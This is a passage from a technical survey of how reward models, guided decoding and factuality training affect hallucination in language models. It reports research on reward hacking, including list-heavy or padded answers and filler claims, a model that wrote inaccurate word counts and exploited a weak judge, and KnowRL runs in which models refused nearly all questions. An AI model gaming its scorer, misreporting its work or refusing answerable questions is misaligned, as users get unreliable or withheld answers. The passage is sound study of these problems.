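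Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much such scorers differ. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet two built on different pretrained models chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for helpful dialogue. Each reward model also rated its own chosen answers higher than the others did, as the winner's curse predicts, and this gap persisted in larger reward models.

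Ensembles of reward models did better than a single one, especially when their members were trained separately from the start. With the largest reward models, the larger judge rated the reranked Reddit summaries above ordinary ones 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their initial training, and 90% for an ensemble whose members did not.

The ensemble members still shared errors, which became clear after reinforcement learning. About half of the answers in the helpfulness task turned into lists, although lists made up only 8% of the preferred answers in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. In each case, all the members rated the same feature highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about borderline cases but underestimate it for text unlike their training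 data, because all members extrapolate in the same way.

In one experiment directly relevant to contextual hallucination, entailment models trained on Adversarial NLI examples rewarded news summaries for agreeing with the article. The system learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors. All the entailment models rewarded this change, and combining them in an ensemble brought only small gains.

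### Ratings without the question

A scorer can also reward the wrong property even when the text has no obvious flaw. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) changed the input to reward models that ranked solutions to mathematics problems. These models estimate whether a solution is correct rather than which answer people prefer. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks for two of the setups.

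| What the reward model sees | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Removing the question reduced the scorer's benefit surprisingly little. With the Llama model, the scorer kept about 70% of it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly measure whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it follows from the question.

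The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers, so a reader could often find an arithmetic mistake without seeing the original problem. Giving the scorer the wrong question removed the whole benefit for the Llama model, so the scorer did use the question when it had one. Changing the numbers in the question also changed the ratings considerably, as it should.

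The result still matters for factual text. Coherence is useful evidence of correctness in mathematics because an error tends to make later steps inconsistent, but a biography with an invented birthplace can be coherent. A reward model that relies on coherence would probably miss such an error, although the experiments did not include factual questions.

### True answers or polished ones

In *RewardBench 2*, general reward models favour true answers on average. Its factuality part has 475 questions from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25%. Some of the inaccurate answers came from models told to include subtle errors. Two language models had to agree on every label. The table lists scores from the benchmark's publication in June 2025, and newer scorers may do better.

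| Scorer | Type | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Qwen2.5-72B | Language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion parameters | Reward model | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model as judge | 67.4% |

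High accuracy with four candidates may not carry over to more. If each wrong answer had the same independent chance of outscoring the right one, a scorer that finds the right answer among four 84.6% of the time would find it among sixteen only 43% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the drop would probably be smaller, but a test with three wrong answers provides little evidence about the rare errors that a larger search would turn up.

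Some of the labels are also wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious items and lists 20 from the factuality part. About ten of these had the wrong label, which is only 2% of the 475 questions, though the audit may not have found every error. In one mislabelled item, a user asked for a description of a frozen Venus. The answer labelled correct said instead that Venus is hot, while the top-rated "wrong" answer described the imaginary planet as requested. In a few of the other listed items, the label was right but the models favoured a smoother wrong answer.

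Besides smoothness, a scorer may also favour length and format over truth. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between reward scores and length, and the lists in the ensemble study suggest that format matters too. There is less evidence that scorers favour a confident tone or agreement with the user. *RewardBench 2*'s factuality score doesn't separate the reasons for choosing a wrong answer, so it can't show whether a confident tone or agreement with a user's mistake was responsible.

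Tests that change only the facts come closer to isolating the cause. *RM-Bench* (2024) starts with correct answers from GPT-4o and has a model insert factual errors into them. After human annotators checked both versions, 183 pairs remained. The answers in each pair are otherwise similar, so a scorer can't rely on one being much longer or better organised. Even so, benchmark scores need checking against actual use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Scores on *RewardBench 2* track best-of-n performance much more closely, although the link was weaker for short factual questions.

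### Which remedies work for hallucination

Most of these remedies have little or no direct evidence for hallucination.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence on hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer candidates | Quality falls after a peak | No direct test in the studies by Khalaf and colleagues or Huang and colleagues |
| Regularised selection (soft best-of-n, pessimism) | A few overrated answers win | No direct test; some success on mathematics and general preferences |
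| Ensembles | Individual reward models make different errors | Small gains for faithful summaries under reinforcement learning; the summaries still omitted numbers |
| A second score for completeness | Answers become short or vague | Fewer invented objects in image captions at the same recall |
| Abstention below a threshold | No candidate is good enough | Fewer unsupported answers in GopherCite, at the cost of some good ones |

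The completeness score has the best evidence for a specific side effect. Image captions had lower recall and KCTS's replies were less natural because the scorers did not rate these properties. Adding a missing property to the rating helps only if it has enough weight. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a factuality reward that already had a relevance term, but the term contributed too little to stop irrelevant claims from raising the reward.

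An abstention threshold doesn't protect against over-optimisation. In the bridge example, suppose the system declines to answer whenever the best rating is below 1. With four candidates, it answers 79% of the time and 90% of its answers are right. With 64, it almost always answers and is right only 27% of the time, because the invented ceremony passes any threshold that the right year passes.

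## Training a model to be factual or honest

Instead of adding a scorer, developers can change the base model's weights so that it writes fewer falsehoods. Such training can serve three aims. A model that tends to call Sydney the capital of Australia could learn to make fewer false claims, either by writing "Canberra" or by leaving the capital out. It could learn to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Or it could learn to be honest, which would leave "Sydney" in place if the model represents that as true. These aims can conflict. A model that refuses every question makes no false claims, but it also withholds answers it could have given correctly.

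### Preference training for fewer false claims

FactTune, a method from 2024, trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the answer with the higher FActScore becomes the preferred one in a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

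where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, $\pi$ the probability that the model now gives an answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability it gave before training. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of a reward model's score. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the better biography by 3 and lowers that of the worse one by 2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.47.

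FLAME (2024) also changes the supervised fine-tuning that comes before this step. Human-written answers may contain facts the model hasn't learned, and training on them could teach it to make things up. For instructions that ask for facts, FLAME therefore trains the model on answers it generated, and for the rest it uses human answers. In the DPO stage, FLAME ranks answers to factual instructions by factual precision and uses a general reward model to rank the others.

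*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained FLAME on the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table compares FActScores on biographies. The win rate is the share of general instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer over the answer from the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO.

| Training | Biographies, original paper | Biographies, retrained | Win rate, retrained |
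|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 | 26.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0% |
| Factuality-aware fine-tuning | 49.5 | 54.6 | 19.3% |
| Factuality-aware fine-tuning and DPO (FLAME) | 47.9 | 54.2 | 37.7% |

FLAME beats ordinary training by 5.6 points in the original paper and by 2.6 in the retrained version. The factuality-aware DPO stage lowered the score in both cases, by 1.6 and 0.4 points, but ordinary DPO lowered it more, by 2.4 and 2.3. Ranking answers by precision thus seems to limit the loss of factuality from preference training rather than make the model more factual. The original paper also claimed no loss of helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2%. The retrained model reached only 37.7%, although the researchers had to replace FLAME's reward models, which its developers never released.

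Ranking by precision also rewards a model for writing less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, try to correct this with a checklist of facts. They sample eight answers per question from the pretrained model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep those that are both supported and important. During reinforcement learning, an answer earns one reward for recall, the share of the checklist it gets right, and another for precision, the share it gets right of the checklist facts it either gets right or contradicts. If the checklist has ten facts and an answer gets five right, contradicts one and omits four, its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 0.83. A separate model rates the truth of claims, including those the checklist doesn't cover.

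Li and colleagues report that training on FActScore alone consistently increased precision but reduced recall, while their method had the best balance of the two on several benchmarks. The literature considered here includes no independent confirmation of these results. The checklist contains only facts that the pretrained model could already produce, so the method can make a model state more of those facts but can't teach it obscure facts.

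### Learning when to answer "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can teach a model to guess even if every training answer is true. Suppose the training data include a question about when an obscure bridge opened, paired with the correct year. If the model has no prior information about the bridge, it can't derive the year from what it already knows, but it can still reduce its loss by learning to answer such questions with a plausible year.

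Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns one blind guess for all the training questions it can't answer. This guess is the distribution of answers that minimises the total loss on those questions:

$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer or the reward function for question $i$. At test time, the model should fall back on the same guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

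They tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they sampled 12 answers from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. In a multiple-choice experiment, the correct letters for familiar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the target for unfamiliar ones was always B or C. On new questions, the model chose the right letter when the subject was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C.

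The same mechanism can teach a model to decline unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar, whereas a model fine-tuned on the original answers gave more wrong answers. A third model, trained with just as many "I don't know" labels but assigned without regard to familiarity, declined familiar questions as often as unfamiliar ones.

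Training labels have to match what the particular model knows, so a developer can't simply reuse a dataset made for another model. Long answers are harder to relabel. A biography, for example, should keep only the facts that the model knows, and Kang and colleagues point out that collecting such texts can be expensive.

A model may need to admit that it can't do a task, as well as that it doesn't know an obscure fact. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HonestLLM*, collected 930 requests that a language model without tools can't fulfil, such as looking up a YouTube channel's current subscriber count. They trained with DPO in two stages. In the first, each pair had one honest and one dishonest answer, neither especially good otherwise, so that the two differed mainly in honesty. In the second, both answers were honest but one was more helpful, for example because it explained where to find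 the count. Training on both goals at once worked less well.

Gao and colleagues report that their methods, which also include a prompting technique, raised a combined score for honesty and helpfulness by 65.3% for Llama 3 8B and by 124.7% for Mistral 7B. A language model graded the answers. The paper's definition of honesty includes giving accurate information and not flattering the user, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's statements better match what it represents as true.

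### How a reward sets the threshold for answering

In reinforcement learning, the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Let these rewards be $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering earns $pa + (1-p)b$ on average, so it beats abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{c-b}{a-b}.$$

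KnowRL, a 2026 method for models that reason before they answer, gives a reward of +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for abstaining. Answering therefore earns more on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds. With a 50% chance of being right, a model would earn 0.5 on average by answering and 1 by abstaining.

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstention | Worth answering above |
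|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, no credit for abstaining | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, credit for abstaining | 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |

Kang and colleagues trained models with the two rules listed under their name in the table, and the models behaved as the thresholds implied. The model trained with the rule that punished abstentions as much as errors increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, while the model trained with the other rule increasingly abstained.

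KnowRL's full reward also has terms for format and for the factual accuracy of the reasoning. The accuracy term applies to wrong answers, which reduces their penalty. If it added 0.5 to the reward for a wrong answer, for example, the threshold would drop to 60%.

The formula gives the best policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right, but training may produce a simpler policy. Suppose a model can correctly answer 30% of the training questions and would get the rest wrong. Under KnowRL's rule, its average reward per question is −0.1 if it answers everything and 1.3 if it answers only the questions it can get right and refuses the rest. Refusing everything gives a reward of 1, which is most of the possible gain over answering everything, and doesn't require the model to identify which questions it can answer.

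*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports this outcome in four of its KnowRL runs, where the model refused 97% to 100% of questions by the end. These runs either skipped KnowRL's initial supervised stage or used the learning rate in its released code, which is ten times the rate in the KnowRL paper. With the supervised stage and the lower rate, the model in another run refused only 0.2% of questions. A refusal by itself earns +1, but this run's average total reward was about −0.64, so the model had hardly learned to abstain.

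KnowRL's published model often declines to answer, which makes its headline result misleading. In the original paper, training raised the model's accuracy on SimpleQA from 1.92% to 4.56%, counting only the questions it attempted. The reproduction found a similar rise on 500 questions, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the share of questions the model declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

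### Tests that reward guessing

Accuracy-only grading sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why hallucinations persist despite so much work to remove them. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI.

Their argument begins with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to classify each one. Leaving out some correction terms, they prove that

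$$\text{share of errors in generated text} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{share of misclassified statements}.$$

If the classifier gets 10% of the statements wrong, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be wrong. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then it would imitate the training text poorly.

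Later training could teach the model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest, and the other guesses with a 10% chance of success. On average, the guesser scores 64 with 36 wrong answers, while the abstainer scores 60 with none. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank an abstention below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

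"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. The penalty is 9 points at a target of 90% and 3 points at 75%, although the paper gives 2 for the latter, which would set the threshold at two thirds. The paper recommends including these targets in the main benchmarks, not only in specialized hallucination tests, because developers care most about the main ones. Evaluators can then vary $t$ and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

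One reply is that better incentives don't give a model the ability to judge its own chances of being right. The KnowRL runs rewarded abstaining, yet the models still learned to refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing. The proof establishes which answers score best on a test, but not how far developers train models towards such scores. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is, and that the best penalty depends on the harm an error would do.

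According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the incentive also comes from human annotators, who often prefer confident answers, and from reward models, which inherit this preference. If so, reforming benchmarks would leave part of the problem in place.

Current models usually don't warn users when they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging was a weak sign of error. These rates imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong, and that discarding every hedged answer would only lower the error rate to 40%. The test measured only unprompted hedges. A model's internal confidence might separate right from wrong answers better than its wording does.

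Reasoning models are often trained, as well as tested, with a score for whether the answer is right or wrong. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared models trained for long reasoning with similar models that lacked this training, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models hallucinated more on three benchmarks. In 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning.

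They attribute part of this to the lack of a useful training signal. If a model is right one time in a hundred, 99 of its attempts get no reward and the correct one changes the weights sharply. If it always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, it never gets the reward for "Canberra", so training doesn't push it to change. But several of the reasoning models in the comparison were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, not with a right-or-wrong reward, so long reasoning or unfamiliar training text might account for some of the difference.

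Li and Ng reward each sentence of the reasoning as well as the final answer. A checking model gives a sentence +1 if the supplied evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The model being trained is therefore rewarded for true sentences and penalized for false ones, whether or not its final answer is right. They report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical results with Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The method needs evidence for each question, and the checking model's mistakes lead to wrong rewards.

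### Conservative reward models

Kang and colleagues found that a reward model also makes a blind guess when it rates unfamiliar answers. If the unfamiliar answers in its training data are mostly true, it learns to rate such answers highly. Reinforcement learning would then encourage the language model to add claims that the reward model can't rate reliably, a form of over-optimisation.

The study compared two reward models for biographies and plot summaries, both based on Llama 2 7B. FActScore supplied the labels, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Under this scoring, including a fact raises the expected score only if the fact is more than 60% likely to be true.

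The standard reward model learned from answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which could include true facts that the small Llama model could not recognise. The conservative reward model learned from the Llama model's own answers. The Llama model mostly makes things up when it writes about an unfamiliar person, so those answers get low scores, and the reward model learns to rate unfamiliar claims low.

| Training of the language model | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
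|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative reward model improved precision by removing false facts rather than cutting true and false ones alike. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model with only supervised fine-tuning invented a yellow dog and its young owner, while the model trained with the conservative reward described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

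Some of the conservative reward model's advantage may come from its training text and not from its caution. It learned from text much like the answers it later rated, whereas the standard reward model learned from another model's text. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final results, so its errors could have inflated the trained model's score.

### Five methods on common tests

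The original papers on factuality training each use their own base model, data and measure, so their gains can't be compared. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, from October 2026, put five methods through the same tests. Besides FLAME and KnowRL, these were:

- **FactAlign**, which labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. An answer counts as good if its combined precision and recall is above the model's own average.
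- **FactGRPO**, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported.
- **FAITH**, which estimates from several samples whether the model knows an answer, writes this estimate into the prompt and adjusts the reward to match.

The researchers trained each method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared it with the same model without factuality training. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, all 817 from TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual instructions. The table leaves out the last group. Precision and $F_1$ come from VeriScore, and "relevant" marks scores calculated after removing claims that don't address the prompt.

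| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, declined | TruthfulQA, right | Biographies, precision | Biographies, relevant precision | Biographies, relevant $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
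| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method was clearly better than the untrained model. Only two improvements were statistically significant, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH had higher precision, but its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims. Its supervised stage used short reference answers from question-answering datasets, which cut the average biography from 274 words to three. FactGRPO raised $F_1$ by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of claims expected in a full answer from 20 to 23.

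On SimpleQA, which model ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. FactGRPO answered 52 of the 1,000 questions correctly and the untrained model 34, so FactGRPO would rank higher on accuracy alone. But FactGRPO also gave 534 wrong answers, compared with the untrained model's 154. KnowRL's rule would rank the untrained model higher, with an average of 0.73 points per question compared with −0.02 for FactGRPO.

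About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, meaning claims that are true but don't answer the prompt. In an early run, the response to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez was a statement that the model had no information about him, followed by general facts about garden designers. It scored 0.93 for factuality, the same as an answer with thirteen claims that are all supported. Another request, for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, produced one of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead.

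The reward clearly favours filler, but the experiment doesn't show that training increased it. The 36% is the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers, and the highest was about 46%. Removing irrelevant claims cut an average of 1.1 supported claims from each FactGRPO biography and 1.4 from each of the untrained model's. For the methods that wrote long answers, it also lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other instructions. These drops are probably overestimates. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and of the claims on which they agreed, they confirmed only 55% of those the filter had marked as irrelevant.

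The measures are unstable enough to hide a modest improvement. Checking biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points. Under the Wikipedia check, FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the untrained model. Switching to a different judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades.

The results also cover only one small model, and the researchers trained each method once, updating small adapters rather than all the weights. They trained FactGRPO for only 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original paper, so their result can't refute the rise in biography precision, from 25.9% to 47.1%, that the paper reported. They ran FAITH without its final retrieval stage, which accounted for most of its published gain, and they trained FLAME on answers written by Llama-2-70B, although the method is designed to use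 the model's own answers.

One method, FactAlign, did improve factuality in its original setup. The published model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting point on a 100-point scale, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. When the researchers applied the method to a smaller model and left out its general-purpose data, the score fell by 2.6 points. This suggests that published gains depend heavily on the data and setup, but it doesn't rule out larger gains from full-scale training.

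### Training a model to confess

None of these rewards compares what a model writes with what it represents as true. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train for honesty more directly. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking receives a further instruction to write a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties.

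A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task and reports it is therefore rewarded for the report and receives no extra penalty for the cheating. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote an inaccurate word count after each sentence, then stated in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

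OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. If the model had broken an instruction in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22% of those violations.

The reward model that judges a confession usually has no ground truth on whether the answer broke a rule. OpenAI still expects training to produce honest confessions, because an accurate confession backed by evidence should be easier to write than an invented one that convinces the judge. In an experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained a model using a weak judge for both answers and confessions. The model learned to write answers that exploited the judge's mistakes, but its confessions became more accurate, since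 reporting the exploit was an easy way to earn the confession reward. OpenAI describes the work as a limited-scale proof of concept, so a model trained for longer might still learn to deceive the judge.

Confessions also leave the false statement in the answer. They could help with hallucinations that conflict with what the model represents as true, such as the one in the promotional brochure for Sydney. If the model represents Sydney as the capital, there is no conflict for it to confess. OpenAI found that most missed confessions were of this kind, with the model having misunderstood an instruction or not recognised its mistake.

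## How guided decoding and training relate

In theory, guided decoding and training can aim for the same distribution of answers. A scorer's ratings define how likely each answer should be, and a developer can either sample from that distribution or train the model to produce it. If both methods succeeded completely, their outputs would be indistinguishable. In practice they fall short in different ways, and several systems combine them by training on the answers the scorer selects.

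### The shared target

When developers train a model on a scorer's ratings with reinforcement learning, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training and $r(y)$ the rating. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

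where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ is the price of each nat. A higher $\beta$ here means weaker guidance, whereas in the formula for soft best-of-n it means stronger guidance.

The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) finds the best distribution in a few lines. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

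The denominators don't sum to one, so we divide them by their total, $Z$, to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The objective then becomes $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible result of training.

Suppose the base model gives a false answer 80% of the time and a true one 20% of the time, and the scorer rates the false answer 0 and the true answer 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the true answer's weight becomes $0.2 \times e^2$, or 1.48, while the false answer's stays at 0.8. Dividing each weight by their total gives the true answer a probability of 0.65 and the false answer 0.35.

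| Distribution | True answer | Average rating | Divergence | Objective at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Target | 65% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.412 |
| Always true | 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.195 |

At this value of $\beta$, always giving the true answer scores slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gives the true answer more than 99.9% of the time.

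The Bayes rule of attribute guidance is a special case. If the rating is the logarithm of a classifier's probability $P(a \mid y)$ and $\beta = 1$, then $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ equals $P(a \mid y)$, and the target is the base probability times $P(a \mid y)$, rescaled. For complete answers, the exponent $\omega$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. If a classifier's estimates for prefixes are exact, choosing one token at a time with an exponent of 1 gives the same distribution over answers. With other exponents, the distributions generally differ, because raising an average to a power is not the same as averaging the powers.

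*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same target distribution in a different way, and its derivation applies whether the ratings come from human preferences or automatic correctness checks. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as a prior and the ratings as evidence. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the model's distribution as close as possible to the target. Decoding methods such as PPLM leave the weights unchanged and are designed to draw samples that resemble those from the target.

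The penalty is essential here. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective no longer depends on the base model when $\beta = 0$. Korbak and colleagues explain that the best policy would then give only the top-rated answers, even if the scorer were perfect. That may be acceptable for a question about the capital of Australia, but a request for a biography would get the same text every time.

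### Why real systems miss the target

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a badly chosen target from a poor approximation of a good one. The bridge example has the first problem, because the scorer overrates an invented opening ceremony. At $\beta = 0.5$, the target assigns 67% probability to the right year and 12% to the ceremony. At $\beta = 0.1$, it assigns 91% to the ceremony. Better sampling or training would not fix this, because it would only match the same target more closely.

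Even with a good scorer, each method has its own approximation errors. Token-level guidance needs the exact value of every prefix, which nobody can compute for long answers. Greedy decoding also departs from the target distribution because it always takes the likeliest token. This can sometimes help, as in the two-answer example, where greedy decoding would give the true answer every time.

Soft best-of-n approaches the target as the number of candidates, $n$, grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its divergence from the target shrinks at a rate of $1/n$. In the two-answer example, the chance of a true answer is 20% with one candidate, 45% with four and 60% with sixteen, compared with 65% in the target.

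Ordinary best-of-n produces a different distribution of answers. If $u$ is the share of the base model's answers rated below $y$, and ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the probability of $y$ by $n u^{n-1}$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting distribution is the exact optimum of the penalised objective with $\ln u$ as the rating and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. With sixteen candidates, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

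This formula uses only the order of the ratings, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to errors in the scorer. An enormous rating would get no extra weight for its size. But this doesn't help in the bridge example, where the ceremony ranks first however small its lead.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that best-of-n is also nearly optimal in how often its answers beat the base model's. No distribution with the same divergence from the base model has a win rate more than one percentage point higher. The scorer decides which answer wins, so the proof does not rule out wins by answers that the scorer overrates.

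Training can miss the target if the network cannot represent it, or if the model generalises poorly from a limited set of training prompts. Developers also have to use samples to estimate the trained model's divergence from the base model. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that these estimates did not reflect, so a model can seem close to the base model while writing noticeably different text.

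### Turning reranking into training

Reranking requires generating $n$ answers every time someone asks a question. Developers can avoid this by sampling $n$ answers to each training prompt, keeping the highest-rated one, and fine-tuning the base model on the answers they keep. The trained model then generates only one answer per question.

With unlimited data, this would reproduce best-of-n exactly. With the data they had, Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the base model. Their method, BoNBoN, also learns from the lowest-rated answers. In theory, best-of-8 should widen the average difference in log-probability between the best and worst of eight answers by

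$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k} = 7 \times 2.59 \approx 18,$$

and BoNBoN trains the model towards this difference. In a dialogue test, it won against the base model much more often than other trained models whose answers had changed in length by a similar amount.

Best-of-n distillation, or BOND, likewise trains the model to match the distribution of a reranker's output. Sessa and colleagues combine two losses. One trains the model to imitate the answers the reranker picks. The other, a reinforcement learning loss, rewards an answer for ranking above the base model's answers to the same prompt. They tested the mixture on XSum news summaries, with an entailment model as the scorer and $n = 8$. An equal mixture matched the best-of-8 distribution better overall than either loss alone, and its summaries ranked higher than those of a model trained only by imitation.

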